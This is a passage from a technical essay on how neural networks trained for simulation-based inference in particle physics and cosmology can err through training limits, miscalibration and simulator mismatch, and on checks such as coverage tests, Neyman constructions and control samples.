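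A physicist who knows the formula can avoid this by supplying m as an input, and a single curve with a peak at the right mass is then enough. This works only if the physicist knows in advance which combination matters. Lipton notes that linear models often need such hand-made inputs to match the accuracy of networks, which can work with nearly raw data, and that elaborate inputs may themselves be hard to interpret. The invariant mass is easy to interpret because every particle physicist knows what it means.

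One can also add terms for pairs of inputs and plot each as a surface. With 30 inputs there are 435 possible pairs and 4,060 triples, so someone has to choose which to include. Räz discusses multivariate adaptive regression splines, a method that builds products of bent lines step by step, keeps those that reduce the error most and then prunes the result. The output shows which inputs interact. The pruning step counts a model as less simple if it uses more inputs or bends, and Räz finds no theoretical justification for any particular balance between the two.

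Additive models work best with a modest number of meaningful inputs that aren't too strongly correlated. A table of patients' ages and test results may come close, but the particles in a jet don't, because their number varies and the effect of a particle's position depends on its energy. The energy flow network also adds up one term per particle, but its second network can represent the interactions that an additive model leaves out.

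## Does a trained network reach the function its loss defines?

Training may fail to find the right function even if the network is flexible enough to represent it. Kuusela's argument concerns what a network learns asymptotically, but physicists train finite networks on finite sets of simulations and stop when the loss no longer improves. How much this matters is separate from how good the simulator is, so we assume for now that simulated and real data follow the same distribution.

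### Three sources of error

In *Simulation-Based Inference*, Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) use a simulated ball throw to explain how a posterior network is trained. The simulator takes the angle of a throw and returns the distance, with random variation from the wind and the measurement. They drew 1,000 angles from a prior, simulated one throw for each, and trained a network to turn a distance into a posterior distribution over angles. A ball can travel 13 metres when thrown at a low angle or a high one, but not at an angle in between, so the correct posterior for 13 metres has two peaks.

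The network's architecture can make this posterior unreachable. Suppose the posterior has two narrow, equally high peaks, centred at 25 and 65 degrees, but the network can only output a single bell curve. The bell curve with the lowest loss is centred at 45 degrees, with a standard deviation of about 20 degrees. It makes 45 degrees the most probable angle, but at that angle the ball would fly well past 13 metres. More simulations would not change this. Deistler and colleagues avoided the problem with a normalizing flow, a type of network that can represent distributions with several peaks.

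Limited data cause a different error. Few of the 1,000 throws land close to 13 metres, so even a flexible network has to use throws that landed elsewhere to estimate the posterior there. The network can also overfit. Dax and colleagues point out that overfitting is worse in simulation-based inference than in ordinary prediction, where a network that has memorised its training data still gets those cases right. In simulation-based inference, each simulated dataset usually occurs only once, with one parameter value. A network that memorises the pair puts all its probability on that value and ignores the others that could have produced the same data, so it is wrong even about its training cases.

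Finally, the optimiser may stop before it reaches the best function the architecture and data allow. Networks trained from different starting weights may then give different outputs.

These errors are hard to detect from the value of the loss, because the lowest possible loss is usually unknown. If a posterior network ends with an average loss of 1.30, the minimum could be 1.29 or 0.80. Dax and colleagues therefore recommend the loss mainly for comparing networks trained on the same data, and for detecting overfitting by comparing training loss with loss on held-out data.

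### The same minimiser, different errors

Several losses lead to the likelihood ratio, and Rizvi and colleagues measured how close networks came to it with each. They used two normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 0.1 and −0.1, for which the true ratio is exp(0.2x). They trained 100 networks with each loss, using a million samples, and calculated the average absolute error of the estimated ratio.

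The error was 0.0083 with cross-entropy and 0.0081 with squared error. It was 0.0150 with the loss that Thaler presented in London, which gives the ratio directly, and 0.0254 with a loss based on square roots. All four losses have the same ideal result, so a physicist could not have predicted these differences from the population minimiser alone.

Much of the difference came from the network's last step, which turns an unrestricted number z into a valid output. A ratio can't be negative, so for the last two losses Rizvi and colleagues first used a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, then tried z² and exp(z) instead.

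| Last step | Error with Thaler's loss | Error with the square-root loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negative values set to zero | 0.0148 | 0.0367 |
| z² | 0.0684 | 0.6756 |
| exp(z) | 0.0083 | 0.0075 |

With exp(z), the two losses did about as well as cross-entropy. Changing this one step altered the error of the square-root loss by a factor of 90, although all three versions can output any positive ratio. The true ratio here is an exponential, so a network with exp(z) only has to learn a straight line. This helps explain the result and suggests the ranking could be different for other distributions.

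All four losses gave similar results near x = 0, where most of the samples were. Few samples lay beyond about x = ±3, and there the estimates from networks trained with the last two losses in their original form moved rapidly away from the true ratio.

### Small errors and large datasets

An error of 0.01 in a ratio would be unimportant for classifying one collision, but a measurement may combine a very large number of collisions. The likelihood ratio for a set of independent collisions is the product of their individual ratios, so its logarithm is the sum of their log ratios. If every log ratio is wrong by 0.001 in the same direction, the total error over 100,000 collisions is 100. By comparison, the usual 95% interval for one parameter contains the values whose log-likelihood is within about 1.9 of the maximum.

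Such errors largely cancel if their signs are random, and would then typically add up to about 0.3 instead of 100. An error that is the same for all parameter values doesn't affect the estimate, because only differences between parameter values matter.

The harmful errors are those that change with the parameter. Suppose each event is a measurement with variance 1, and a physicist wants to estimate its mean θ. If the network's log ratio is too high by 0.001 × θ for each event, the estimate is too high by 0.001, however many events there are. With 100,000 events the standard error is 0.0032, about three times the bias. With ten million events the standard error falls to 0.00032, about a third of the bias. A network that is accurate enough for one dataset can therefore be too inaccurate for a larger one.

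Dax and colleagues describe a related problem with posterior networks. To combine n events, one multiplies their n posteriors and divides by the prior n − 1 times, because each posterior contains the prior once. Any error in the network's learned prior is then raised to roughly the nth power. If the network makes one parameter value 0.1% too probable relative to another, combining 10,000 events makes it too probable by a factor of about 22,000.

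### The trust crisis and its remedies

In 2021, Joeri Hermans, Arnaud Delaunoy and colleagues asked in *A Trust Crisis in Simulation-Based Inference?* whether posteriors from the methods then in use were wide enough. Their test works with any simulator. It draws a parameter value from the prior, simulates data with it, and computes the region that should contain the parameter with, say, 95% probability. After many repetitions, about 95% of the regions should contain the value that produced the data. If only 80% do, the method is overconfident.

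They applied this to networks that estimate posteriors, likelihoods and likelihood ratios, and to older methods that keep the parameter values whose simulated data resemble the observations. Their test problems included a queue, an epidemic, predator and prey populations, particle collisions and gravitational waves. Every method they tested could produce overconfident posteriors. Averaging several networks made the results more reliable but did not eliminate the overconfidence.

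*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) presents this study and the remedies that Delaunoy and others developed after it. Delaunoy argues that overconfidence does more damage in science than excessive caution. An interval that is too narrow may lead scientists to reject a correct theory and stop exploring it, while one that is too wide only leaves them unable to reject a wrong theory.

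His first remedy, called balancing, was designed for ratio estimation. Here a classifier learns to tell genuine pairs of a parameter value and its simulated data from pairs matched at random. Its output d is the estimated probability that a pair is genuine, and d/(1 − d) estimates how many times more probable the data are under that parameter value than on average over the prior. For the ideal classifier,

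(mean of d over genuine pairs) + (mean of d over random pairs) = 1.

Balancing adds a penalty to the loss whenever the two means don't add up to 1. The penalty is zero for the ideal classifier, so with unlimited data the minimiser stays the same. With limited data, the penalty steers training away from many overconfident solutions. It doesn't guarantee the right one, since a classifier that has learned nothing and always outputs 1/2 also satisfies the condition. That classifier returns the prior as its posterior, which is wrong but not overconfident. In Delaunoy's experiments, balanced methods were often either close to calibrated or underconfident, and he extended the idea from ratio estimation to other methods.

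Another remedy is to use Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible sets of weights instead of relying on one. Delaunoy found that they reduced overconfidence compared with similar methods that didn't use them. They need no penalty and can work with few training simulations, so they suit slow simulators.

Leonte, Huser and Veraart (2026) write in *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* that penalties of this kind do not fully correct miscalibration. Other researchers have built coverage into the loss itself, but this requires posterior samples during training and takes too much computation with more than two or three parameters. Leonte and colleagues also found that ratio networks can misplace the peak of the likelihood, so the estimate may be wrong as well as its uncertainty.

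They trace the difficulty to the classifier's task. When data are very informative, genuine pairs look so different from random ones that almost any classifier can separate them. It can reach a low loss by outputting values close to 0 and 1, without learning how large the ratio is. Earlier mathematical results show that the number of samples needed for an accurate ratio grows exponentially with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two kinds of pairs. At a divergence of 20, the exponential (e^20) is about 485 million.

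Leonte and colleagues therefore split the ratio into a product of easier ones, adding one parameter at a time, and proved that the divergences of the parts add up to the original divergence. If four parameters each contribute 5, the four exponentials add up to only about 600. These figures leave out constants and are not actual sample sizes, but they show why the split helps and that two ways of learning the same function can need very different amounts of data.

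### A likelihood ratio at the Large Hadron Collider

*An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024) gives the most detailed example of what physicists do about these errors. ATLAS is one of the large experiments at the collider. The paper describes a method for measuring off-shell Higgs bosons, which are produced with a mass far from the usual value. Each decays into two Z bosons, which then decay into four electrons or muons. The parameter of interest is the signal strength μ, the rate of this process divided by the rate that the standard theory of particle physics predicts.

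Other processes produce the same four particles, and quantum mechanics doesn't allow physicists to simply add the two contributions. They interfere, which in this case reduces the number of events. If S is the expected distribution of events from the Higgs signal alone, B the distribution from the background alone, and T the distribution from both together at μ = 1, the distribution for any μ is

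(μ − √μ) S + √μ T + (1 − √μ) B.

This formula equals T at μ = 1, B at μ = 0, and −0.25 S + 0.5 T + 0.5 B at μ = 0.25. Dividing it by S leaves only two unknown functions of the data, T/S and B/S. ATLAS trained classifiers to estimate these two ratios, and the formula then gives the likelihood ratio for every μ. No network has to learn how the data depend on μ, because that dependence is known from theory.

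Each classifier has five hidden layers of 1,000 nodes and takes ten measured quantities as inputs. The collaboration trained 500 of them per ratio, each on a randomly resampled version of the simulated data, and averaged their outputs. The training took about 4,000 GPU hours.

Physicists had used classifiers in such measurements before, but in a way that made training errors less harmful. They sorted events into the bins of a histogram according to the classifier's output, then used simulation to predict the number of events in each bin. A badly trained classifier makes this kind of measurement less precise but does not bias it, because the probability of a given count in a bin follows from a known formula. The new method uses the classifier's output as the ratio, so an error in the output can bias the estimate.

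The collaboration therefore checks the ratios in several ways. If the estimates of B/S are right, weighting each simulated signal event by its estimated ratio should make the signal sample look like background. The physicists compare histograms of the two samples, including histograms of a quantity the classifiers were not given. They can also train a new classifier to tell the reweighted signal from simulated background, which should be impossible. To check calibration, they take events with an output near 0.7, for example, and see whether about 70% of them belong to the class whose probability the output estimates. Finally, they run the whole analysis on simulated data with known values of μ.

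All of these checks can be done without knowing which features the networks use. The collaboration suggests one plot that comes close to an interpretation. It shows how much events of each total mass contribute to the comparison between two values of μ, and events above 750 GeV (about six times the usual Higgs mass) contributed nothing. The collaboration cautions that contributions from events with the same mass but different angles could cancel without the plot showing it.

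ATLAS compared the method with a histogram analysis on a simplified version of the measurement, using simulated data with μ = 1. The histogram analysis used one fixed quantity and 15 bins, and found two values of μ that fitted well, one of them wrong. Choosing a new quantity for each value of μ made the wrong value fit much less well, and removing the bins improved the result further. ATLAS also applied the method to real collisions and measured μ as 0.87, with a 68% interval from 0.33 to 1.62. The expected precision was significantly better than in its earlier analysis of the same collisions.

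ATLAS estimated the error from limited simulation by drawing many random selections from its trained networks, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the averages varied. Shyamsundar (2025), in *Comment on "An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS"*, objects that this misses the error completely. ATLAS trained all the networks on resampled versions of the same simulated dataset, so if that dataset happens to contain too many events of some kind, the excess affects every network and comparing them with each other can't reveal it.

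Shyamsundar demonstrated this on a much simpler problem, estimating the mean of a normal distribution from a million values with a standard deviation of 100. The true standard error is 100/√1,000,000 = 0.1. With 1,000 resampled datasets, the ATLAS procedure gave 0.0032, about thirty times too small, and adding more resampled datasets would shrink it towards zero. The estimate was 4.96 and the true mean was 5. This difference of 0.04 is well within the true standard error but more than ten times the one the procedure gave. Shyamsundar expects the effect on the Higgs result to be small, because limited simulation contributed only a small part of its total uncertainty. His criticism still shows that agreement between retrained networks is weak evidence that they are right, unless they learned from independent simulations.

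### Two kinds of coverage

Checks on simulated data often report coverage, but the word has two meanings, which Kuusela said people often confuse. Marginal coverage is an average over parameter values drawn from a prior. Conditional coverage requires that, for every fixed value of the parameter, the interval contain that value in the stated share of repetitions. Conditional coverage implies marginal coverage, but not the other way round.

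The difference matters even for a network that has reached its population minimiser exactly. Suppose θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the data are one measurement x with mean θ and variance 1. The correct posterior is normal with mean x/2 and variance 1/2, so the 90% interval is x/2 ± 1.16. This interval contains θ in exactly 90% of cases when averaged over the prior, but the share is quite different for particular values of θ.

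| True θ | Share of intervals that contain it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 25% |

The prior pulls every estimate towards 0, which makes estimates more accurate if θ is near 0 and less accurate if it is far away. This is not an error in the network. A Bayesian who believes the prior would accept these intervals because values as large as 3 are rare, but a particle physicist measuring a constant of nature would not, because the constant has only one value, which could be 3.

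Marginal coverage is also a weak test of what a network has learned. Dax and colleagues point out that a network which ignores the data and always returns the prior passes it perfectly. In this example, that network's 90% interval would be −1.64 to 1.64 whatever the measurement, and 90% of the values drawn from the prior fall in that range. Almost all available tests have a similar limitation, since an accurate network must pass them but an inaccurate one might pass too. Dax and colleagues recommend using several different tests, and note that conventional methods of computing posteriors have no complete test either.

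### Valid results from an imperfect network

Physicists can often avoid asking whether a network has found the right function. *A guide for deploying Deep Learning in LHC searches* (Nachman, 2019) treats a trained network as a fixed function of the data, like any other quantity a physicist might calculate. The mass of a jet, for example, is a complicated function of the jet's particles, and nobody asks about the uncertainty of its definition. Physicists need to know how the function's values are distributed under each hypothesis, and they can get that from simulation.

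Suppose a physicist has ten events that are either all background or all signal. Each event has a measurement with variance 1 and a mean of 0 for background or 1 for signal. The best score is the sum of the ten measurements. The physicist simulates many sets of ten background events, finds the score that only 5% of them exceed, and reports a signal if the real data score higher. This test gives a false alarm for 5% of background sets and detects 94% of signal sets.

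Suppose a badly trained network adds an irrelevant quantity to each measurement, also with variance 1 and with the same distribution for signal and background. If the physicist repeats the simulation with this network's score, the threshold rises. False alarms still occur in 5% of cases, but the test detects only 72% of real signals. The test is less sensitive because of the poor training, but it is still valid, and the physicist did not need to know that the network was using an irrelevant feature to make it so.

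This protection disappears if the physicist assumes the network's output is the true ratio and takes the threshold from a textbook formula. The threshold would then be the one for the correct score, and the bad network's score would exceed it in about 12% of background sets instead of 5%. Nachman describes this as the exception to his rule. He advises simulating the distribution of the score if the network's error could be large, even though this takes more computing.

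The same idea gives intervals with conditional coverage. For each possible value of a parameter, the physicist simulates many experiments and finds a range that contains the score in, say, 95% of them. The interval is the set of parameter values whose ranges contain the observed score. Statisticians call this the Neyman construction. ATLAS used it for the Higgs measurement and illustrated it with 15,000 simulated experiments at a single value of μ.

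In practice, the thresholds can still depend on a network. Some simulated events in such analyses have negative weights, so analysts cannot draw realistic experiments from them directly. ATLAS suggests starting from another sample and reweighting it with a ratio estimated by networks. These networks are different from the one that produces the score, and the collaboration puts them through the same checks.

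*Trustworthy scientific inference for inverse problems with generative models* (Carzon, Masserano and colleagues, 2025) applies the construction to posterior networks, using the posterior density at a parameter value as the score for that value. A second model, trained on separate calibration data with known parameters, estimates the score below which each value can be rejected. In the example with the normal prior, a 90% interval would contain θ = 0 if x/2 is within 0.82 of it, and θ = 3 if x/2 is within 2.14 of it, whereas the original interval allowed a distance of 1.16 for both. Coverage would then be 90% at every value of θ.

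Carzon and colleagues tested this on a network that inferred the temperatures and other properties of stars from their light. The training sample was not representative of all stars, and in large parts of the parameter space the network's 90% regions almost never contained the true values. After the adjustment, coverage was about 90% everywhere. The calibration data may have a different mix of parameter values from the real data, but they must come from the same physical process. The second model also has to be accurate, so Carzon and colleagues check the final coverage on another set of labelled data.

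These methods support a stronger version of Kuusela's view than his own argument does. He inferred what the network learns from its loss, but a physicist who sets thresholds by simulation gets valid results even if the network learned something else. The loss is then needed only to explain why the results should also be precise. The methods require many simulations, and the number grows quickly with the number of parameters.

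### Correcting a network with labelled data

Not every field has a simulator, but there may be a small set of cases for which people know the right answers. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed prediction-powered inference for this situation in 2023. To estimate an average, they combine a network's predictions f for many unlabelled cases with a correction from a few labelled ones:

estimate = (mean of f over unlabelled cases) + (mean of y − f over labelled cases),

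where y is the right answer. If the network's predictions are too high on average, the second term is negative by about the same amount, and the error cancels.

Suppose astronomers want to know what share of galaxies have spiral arms. A network classifies a million images and identifies 30% as spirals. People have also classified 1,000 randomly chosen images that the network was not trained on. In 6.5% of these, only the network identified a spiral, and in 2.5%, only the people did. Subtracting the difference of 4 percentage points from 30% gives an estimate of 26%. Its 95% interval is about ±1.8 points, compared with ±2.7 from the 1,000 human classifications alone.

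The interval is valid for large samples whatever the network has learned, as long as the labelled images are a random sample of the same population. As with Nachman's thresholds, errors in the network affect only precision. A better network makes the interval narrower, and a very bad one could make it wider than if the astronomers had ignored the network. The labels have to be right, however, so the method requires trust in the people who classified the images instead of in the network.

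Double machine learning, which Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues developed for causal questions, tolerates errors in a different way. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the effect of a treatment on an outcome when many background variables influence both. One network predicts the outcome from the background variables, and another predicts who gets the treatment. The researcher subtracts each prediction from the actual value and fits a line to what remains. The predictions for each part of the data come from networks trained on other parts.

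The bias in the result depends mainly on the product of the two networks' errors. If each network is off by about 0.1, the bias is of the order of 0.01, which is comparable to the statistical error with 10,000 cases. So the networks don't have to be very accurate, but they do have to be reasonably close to their population minimisers, which prediction-powered inference doesn't require. The background variables must also include everything important that affects both treatment and outcome, and no property of the networks can ensure this.

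### When the loss leaves the answer open

All of this assumes a single right function to approach. In unfolding, which removes a detector's blurring from a measured distribution, the data may barely determine the answer. Suppose a detector sorts events into two bins but puts 40% of the events from each bin into the other. It records 520 events in the first bin and 480 in the second. The true distribution that would give exactly these numbers is 600 and 400. But chance shifts the recorded difference of 40 by about 32 either way, and undoing the blurring multiplies both numbers by five, so the estimated true difference is 200 ± 158. If the detector mixed the bins completely, every true distribution would fit equally well.

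OmniFold, one of the main neural methods for unfolding, approaches the answer iteratively, as Dax and colleagues explain. It starts from a simulation that contains both the true and the blurred version of every event. A classifier compares the blurred simulation with the real data, and the resulting ratios become weights for the simulated events. Because each event also has a true version, the same weights change the simulated true distribution. The procedure then repeats from the new distribution. OmniFold doesn't require bins and can unfold many quantities at once. ATLAS has used a method of this type to unfold 24 quantities together.

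With two bins, one can do the calculation without a network. If the simulation starts with 500 true events in each bin, the first step changes the counts to 504 and 496, and five steps bring them to about 518 and 482. The procedure would eventually reach 600 and 400, but physicists usually stop after a few steps because continuing amplifies random fluctuations in the data. If the simulation starts with 550 and 450 instead, the first bin is above 550 after five steps. The answer therefore depends on the starting simulation and on when the physicist stops.

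Each classifier in this procedure has a well-defined population minimiser, and the example assumes that each one reaches it. Even so, a physicist who knew their losses could not tell which of the many possible distributions the method will report. If Kuusela's conjecture about regularisation is right, the networks introduce further biases. To identify them, a physicist could unfold simulated data with different known true distributions and see which ones the method reproduces badly. This would again test the method's behaviour, and would not require an account of the features its networks use.

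A loss can also leave the answer open because it averages over the data, and so determines the best function only for inputs that occur in them. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called a related problem underspecification in 2020. They trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points and found that they did about equally well on ordinary test images, but differed much more on images with added blur or noise. They found similar differences in medical models, for example among networks for diagnosing eye disease when the images came from a type of camera that was not in the training data.

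They introduced the problem with an epidemic model, which doesn't involve a neural network. At the start of an outbreak, the number of infected people grows at a rate equal to the infection rate minus the recovery rate. Rates of 0.3 and 0.1 per day produce the same early growth as rates of 0.5 and 0.3, so early data can't distinguish them. In a standard model, the first pair eventually infects about 94% of the population and the second about 68%. Testing both pairs on more data from the same weeks would not show which is right.

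The networks that Rizvi and colleagues trained also agreed where samples were plentiful and diverged where they were rare. This is mostly harmless when the real data resemble the simulations, because few real events fall where the networks disagree. The disagreement matters when real events occur where the simulations rarely or never produce them.

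## What happens when the training simulations differ from real data?

A network can reach the population minimiser of its loss exactly and still give wrong answers on real data, because that minimiser is optimal for the simulator's distribution and real data may follow a different one. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) points out that even converged training doesn't guarantee accurate posteriors, particularly if the simulator is wrong.

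### An offset that no internal test can find

Suppose again that a physicist estimates a mean θ from measurements with variance 1. This time the network is perfectly trained, but the simulator wrongly adds 0.1 to every measurement. The network learns to subtract this offset, so its estimate is the average measurement minus 0.1, which is right for simulated data. Real measurements have no such offset, so if the true θ is 2, the estimate approaches 1.9, not 2, as the experiment records more measurements.

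With 10,000 events the standard error is 0.01, so the estimate is ten standard errors from the truth. More data only narrow the 95% intervals around the wrong value, as with a biased network.

| Events | Standard error | Simulated experiments whose interval contains θ | Real experiments whose interval contains θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 95% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 95% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 95% | almost none |

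A coverage test inside the simulator can only produce the third column, so the network passes every time.

Comparing the simulator with the real data wouldn't help either, because real data with θ = 2 have the same distribution as simulated data with θ = 1.9. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* calls a simulator misspecified only if no parameter value reproduces the true distribution, so this simulator is not misspecified by that definition.

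This network is also completely interpretable, because its formula is an average minus 0.1. Someone who already knew that the detector had no offset would notice the mistake in the formula, but they could have found the same mistake in the simulator's code.

### Training on Pythia and testing on Herwig

Nobody knows the right answers for real collisions, so physicists often measure this kind of error by training a network on one simulator and testing it on another. Herwig, an alternative to Pythia, uses a different model of how quarks and gluons turn into observable particles, a step nobody can calculate from first principles. For many properties of jets, the two programs' predictions lie on either side of the truth, a pattern that *Is infrared-collinear safe information all you need for jet classification?* (2023) calls the "Pythia-Herwig sandwich".

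Gambhir, LeBlanc and Zhou (2025), in *The Pareto frontier of resilient jet tagging*, trained many taggers on Pythia jets and tested them on jets from both Pythia and Herwig. The two tasks were separating quark jets from gluon jets and picking out jets from top quarks. The taggers ranged from single quantities, such as the number of particles in the jet, through energy flow networks to large transformers, the type of network used in modern language models. A tagger was considered resilient if its AUC differed little between the two programs.

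The most complex taggers had the highest AUC on Pythia jets but were less resilient than simple taggers based on physical principles. The Pareto frontier in the title is the set of taggers that no other tagger beats on both AUC and resilience. The three physicists tried to get past it by training small networks to copy a large one's output. Many improved, but none got beyond the frontier.

A small change in AUC can come with a larger change in how much background a network accepts. In *Exploring the Universality of Hadronic Jet Classification* (2022), an image-based network tested on Pythia jets had an AUC of 0.92 when trained on Pythia and 0.91 when trained on Herwig. With both versions set to accept half the signal, the Pythia-trained one let through 3.5% of the background and the Herwig-trained one let through 4.6%.

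Gambhir, LeBlanc and Zhou also traced the error's effect on a measurement of the share of quark jets in a mixed sample. In a simplified version, suppose a tagger accepts 60% of quark jets and 20% of gluon jets in Pythia. If it accepts 40% of a mixed sample, a physicist using those rates will infer that half the jets are quark jets. But if Herwig's quark jets look slightly different and the tagger accepts only 50% of them, it will accept 35% of an evenly mixed Herwig sample, and the physicist will infer a quark share of 37.5%.

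They made the actual estimate by maximum likelihood, using each jet's likelihood ratio from one of two particle flow networks. These networks are similar to the energy flow network but have no built-in limit on the influence of soft particles. One was large, and the other was small and more resilient. To calibrate the estimates, they trained more classifiers to distinguish Pythia jets from Herwig jets, then used the resulting ratios to reweight one sample to resemble the other. They retrained the networks ten times to see how much the results varied.

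| Network | True quark share | Estimate, Pythia jets | Estimate, Herwig jets | Herwig jets after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50% | 49.0 ± 0.5% | 29.6 ± 0.7% | 52.9 ± 0.6% |
| Large | 25% | 25.3 ± 0.5% | 12.5 ± 0.5% | 30.5 ± 0.6% |
| Small | 50% | 50.4 ± 1.3% | 33.6 ± 1.6% | 47.8 ± 1.7% |
| Small | 25% | 25.8 ± 1.3% | 15.7 ± 1.4% | 26.8 ± 1.3% |

Both networks gave good estimates on Pythia jets, but without calibration they were badly wrong on Herwig jets. After calibration, the small network's estimates were within two standard errors of the truth, while the large network's were five and nine standard errors away. Gambhir, LeBlanc and Zhou conclude that a less accurate but more resilient tagger can give a less biased result.

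The evidence for this is clearer at a quark share of 25%, where the large network missed by 5.5 percentage points and the small one by 1.8. At 50%, the large network missed by 2.9 points and the small one by 2.2, and the small network counts as unbiased mainly because its estimates varied more. The stated errors also leave out the uncertainty in the reweighting. Because each tagger was calibrated with networks of its own size, the experiment can't show whether the large tagger or the large reweighting networks caused the remaining bias.

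### From one simulated universe to another

Cosmologists also have several simulators. These follow dark matter and gas but can't resolve individual stars or black holes, so they use approximate recipes for how exploding stars and growing black holes push gas around. The CAMELS project has produced thousands of simulated universes with different recipes, so researchers can train a network on one set, or suite, and test it on another.

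In *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite*, Nagamine, Oku and colleagues (2026) took a network that others had trained on the IllustrisTNG suite and applied it unchanged to 201 simulations from their own suite, CROCODILE. The network uses the positions and velocities of galaxies to estimate the matter density Ωm (the share of the universe's energy that consists of matter) and σ8 (a measure of how unevenly the matter is spread).

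| Parameter | Typical error, IllustrisTNG | Typical error, all of CROCODILE | Typical error, CROCODILE runs with familiar galaxy numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ωm | 0.035 | 0.132 | 0.053 |
| σ8 | 0.093 | 0.124 | 0.107 |

On the full CROCODILE set, the network did no better than guessing the average value every time. In several simulated universes with a true Ωm between about 0.35 and 0.5, it estimated only 0.07 to 0.12. Its stated uncertainties didn't grow to match. The squared error divided by the squared stated uncertainty should average about 1, but it averaged 30 for Ωm and 25 for σ8, even without the three worst cases for each parameter. Nagamine and colleagues warn that nothing in the network's output showed that the data were unfamiliar, so nobody would have noticed the failure on real observations.

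They then looked for the cause. In 46 of the 201 simulations there were more galaxies than in any simulation the network had trained on, and almost all the extreme errors in Ωm came from these 46. The last column of the table leaves out these simulations. To see how the number of galaxies affected the network's estimates, they changed a technical setting to raise the number from 5,100 to 9,200, while keeping the cosmology and starting conditions fixed. The estimate of Ωm fell from 0.34 to 0.31, and the estimate of σ8 rose from 0.74 to 0.89. The network had therefore learned to associate extra galaxies mainly with more uneven matter.

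This explains the network's behaviour well in terms of a feature, and it came from a controlled experiment. But Nagamine and colleagues looked for the explanation only after the network had failed a test on a second suite. Simply comparing galaxy numbers with the training range would have flagged the same 46 simulations. That check would not have been enough for σ8, whose stated uncertainties were still far too small in the remaining 155.

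A network that works on a second suite of simulations can still fail on a third. *Robust marginalization of baryonic effects for cosmological inference at the field level* (2021) describes a network that was trained on IllustrisTNG maps of matter and worked almost as well on a suite called SIMBA, with average errors of 3.9% for Ωm and 2.6% for σ8. When Ni and colleagues (2023), in *The CAMELS project*, tested the network on a third suite, ASTRID, its estimates of σ8 were biased. This was surprising because ASTRID's maps look more like IllustrisTNG's than SIMBA's do. Ni and colleagues speculated that the network relied on some complicated feature that IllustrisTNG and SIMBA happened to share, possibly a numerical artefact, and left identifying it to future work.

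Some networks transfer better. In *Galaxy Phase-Space and Field-Level Cosmology* (2025), a network trained on a simpler kind of galaxy model gave errors near 10% across several other models and simulations. That figure excludes catalogues whose error was too large compared with the stated uncertainty. Identifying those catalogues requires knowing the right answer, so nobody could exclude them in the same way with real observations.

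### Recognising unfamiliar data

If a network can't signal that its input is unusual, another method has to detect this. Louppe (2024) said in *Highlights* that neural density estimators "do not know what they do not know", and that real data may be unfamiliar to the network if the simulator is wrong.

Deistler and colleagues recommend several checks. The simplest is to plot the simulated data and see whether the real data fall within their range. A more thorough one is to train a separate network to estimate how probable any dataset is under the simulator, and to be suspicious if the real data are far less probable than the simulated data. Researchers can do both checks before training the network that does the inference. After training it, they can run the simulator at parameter values to which the network assigns high probability and compare the results with the observations.

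For complicated data, *BayesFlow 2* (2026) applies such checks to the summaries that a network has learned to extract. This makes the checks easier to compute but can hide a fault. Suppose the real measurements in the offset example had a variance of 1.2 instead of 1. With 10,000 events, a physicist would know the variance to within about 0.017 and notice the difference. But if the network's only summary is the average measurement, a check on that summary would miss it.

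The example also shows that unfamiliar data and wrong answers are separate problems. The larger variance is easy to detect, but it leaves the estimate unbiased and makes its stated error only 9% too small. The offset ruins the estimate and is undetectable. Passing these checks is therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems, and failing them is a reason to investigate but doesn't show how wrong the answer is. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) concludes that no method fully resolves cases in which the structure of the simulator is wrong.

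### Nuisance parameters and control samples

Particle physicists protect themselves mainly by modeling the simulation's possible faults. In the offset example, they would replace the fixed 0.1 with an unknown number δ. This is a nuisance parameter, meaning one that affects the data but isn't what they want to measure. They can't separate θ from δ using the main data alone, because the measurements depend only on the sum of the two. They therefore need a control sample, which here means real events with a known θ.

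With 2,500 such events, they could measure δ with a standard error of 0.02 and would find a value near zero. The standard error of θ would be √(0.01² + 0.02²), or about 0.022, which is more than twice as large as before, but the interval would contain the true value in 95% of real experiments. This method doesn't require knowing which features the network uses.

*Model misspecification meets ML* (Held, 2024) describes how physicists do this on a larger scale. They multiply the likelihood of the main data by the likelihood of separate calibration measurements. An analysis can have on the order of a hundred nuisance parameters, and running the simulator for every combination of their values would take too long. Physicists usually vary one parameter at a time, interpolate between the results and assume that the effects combine simply.

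The method handles only simulation faults that somebody has thought of. It also works poorly when the uncertainty is a choice between two simulation programs, such as Pythia and Herwig. Physicists can invent a parameter that interpolates between them, but nature may not match any value of that parameter. Held calls such uncertainties "inherently problematic".

Physicists can also use control samples to test the network directly. They choose a type of collision they understand well and compare the network's outputs for real and simulated events. *Deep Learning and its Application to LHC Physics* (2018) notes that this comparison partly validates the network's function without giving any insight into its structure. However, control events may differ from the events of interest in exactly the respect that the simulator gets wrong.

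### Restricting the network to trusted features

Researchers can also withhold information from the network if they don't trust the simulator to get it right. They choose what to withhold before training, based on what they know about the features, so nobody has to interpret the finished network.

Restricting a network to inputs that cosmologists trust does not always make it more accurate on unfamiliar simulations. Cosmologists have reason to trust galaxy velocities, which come from large-scale gravity and depend less directly on uncertain models of galaxy formation. Baldwin, Genel and Villaescusa-Navarro (2026), in *Inductive Biases in Field-Level Cosmological Inference from Galaxy Catalogs*, trained networks on velocities alone. The average error of these networks in the matter density, Ωm, was about 18% on the training suite and 25% on other suites. Networks that also used positions and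 the links between neighbouring galaxies had errors of about 10% on the training suite and 10–17% on the others. The two kinds of network also had different architectures, so the inputs may not explain the whole difference.

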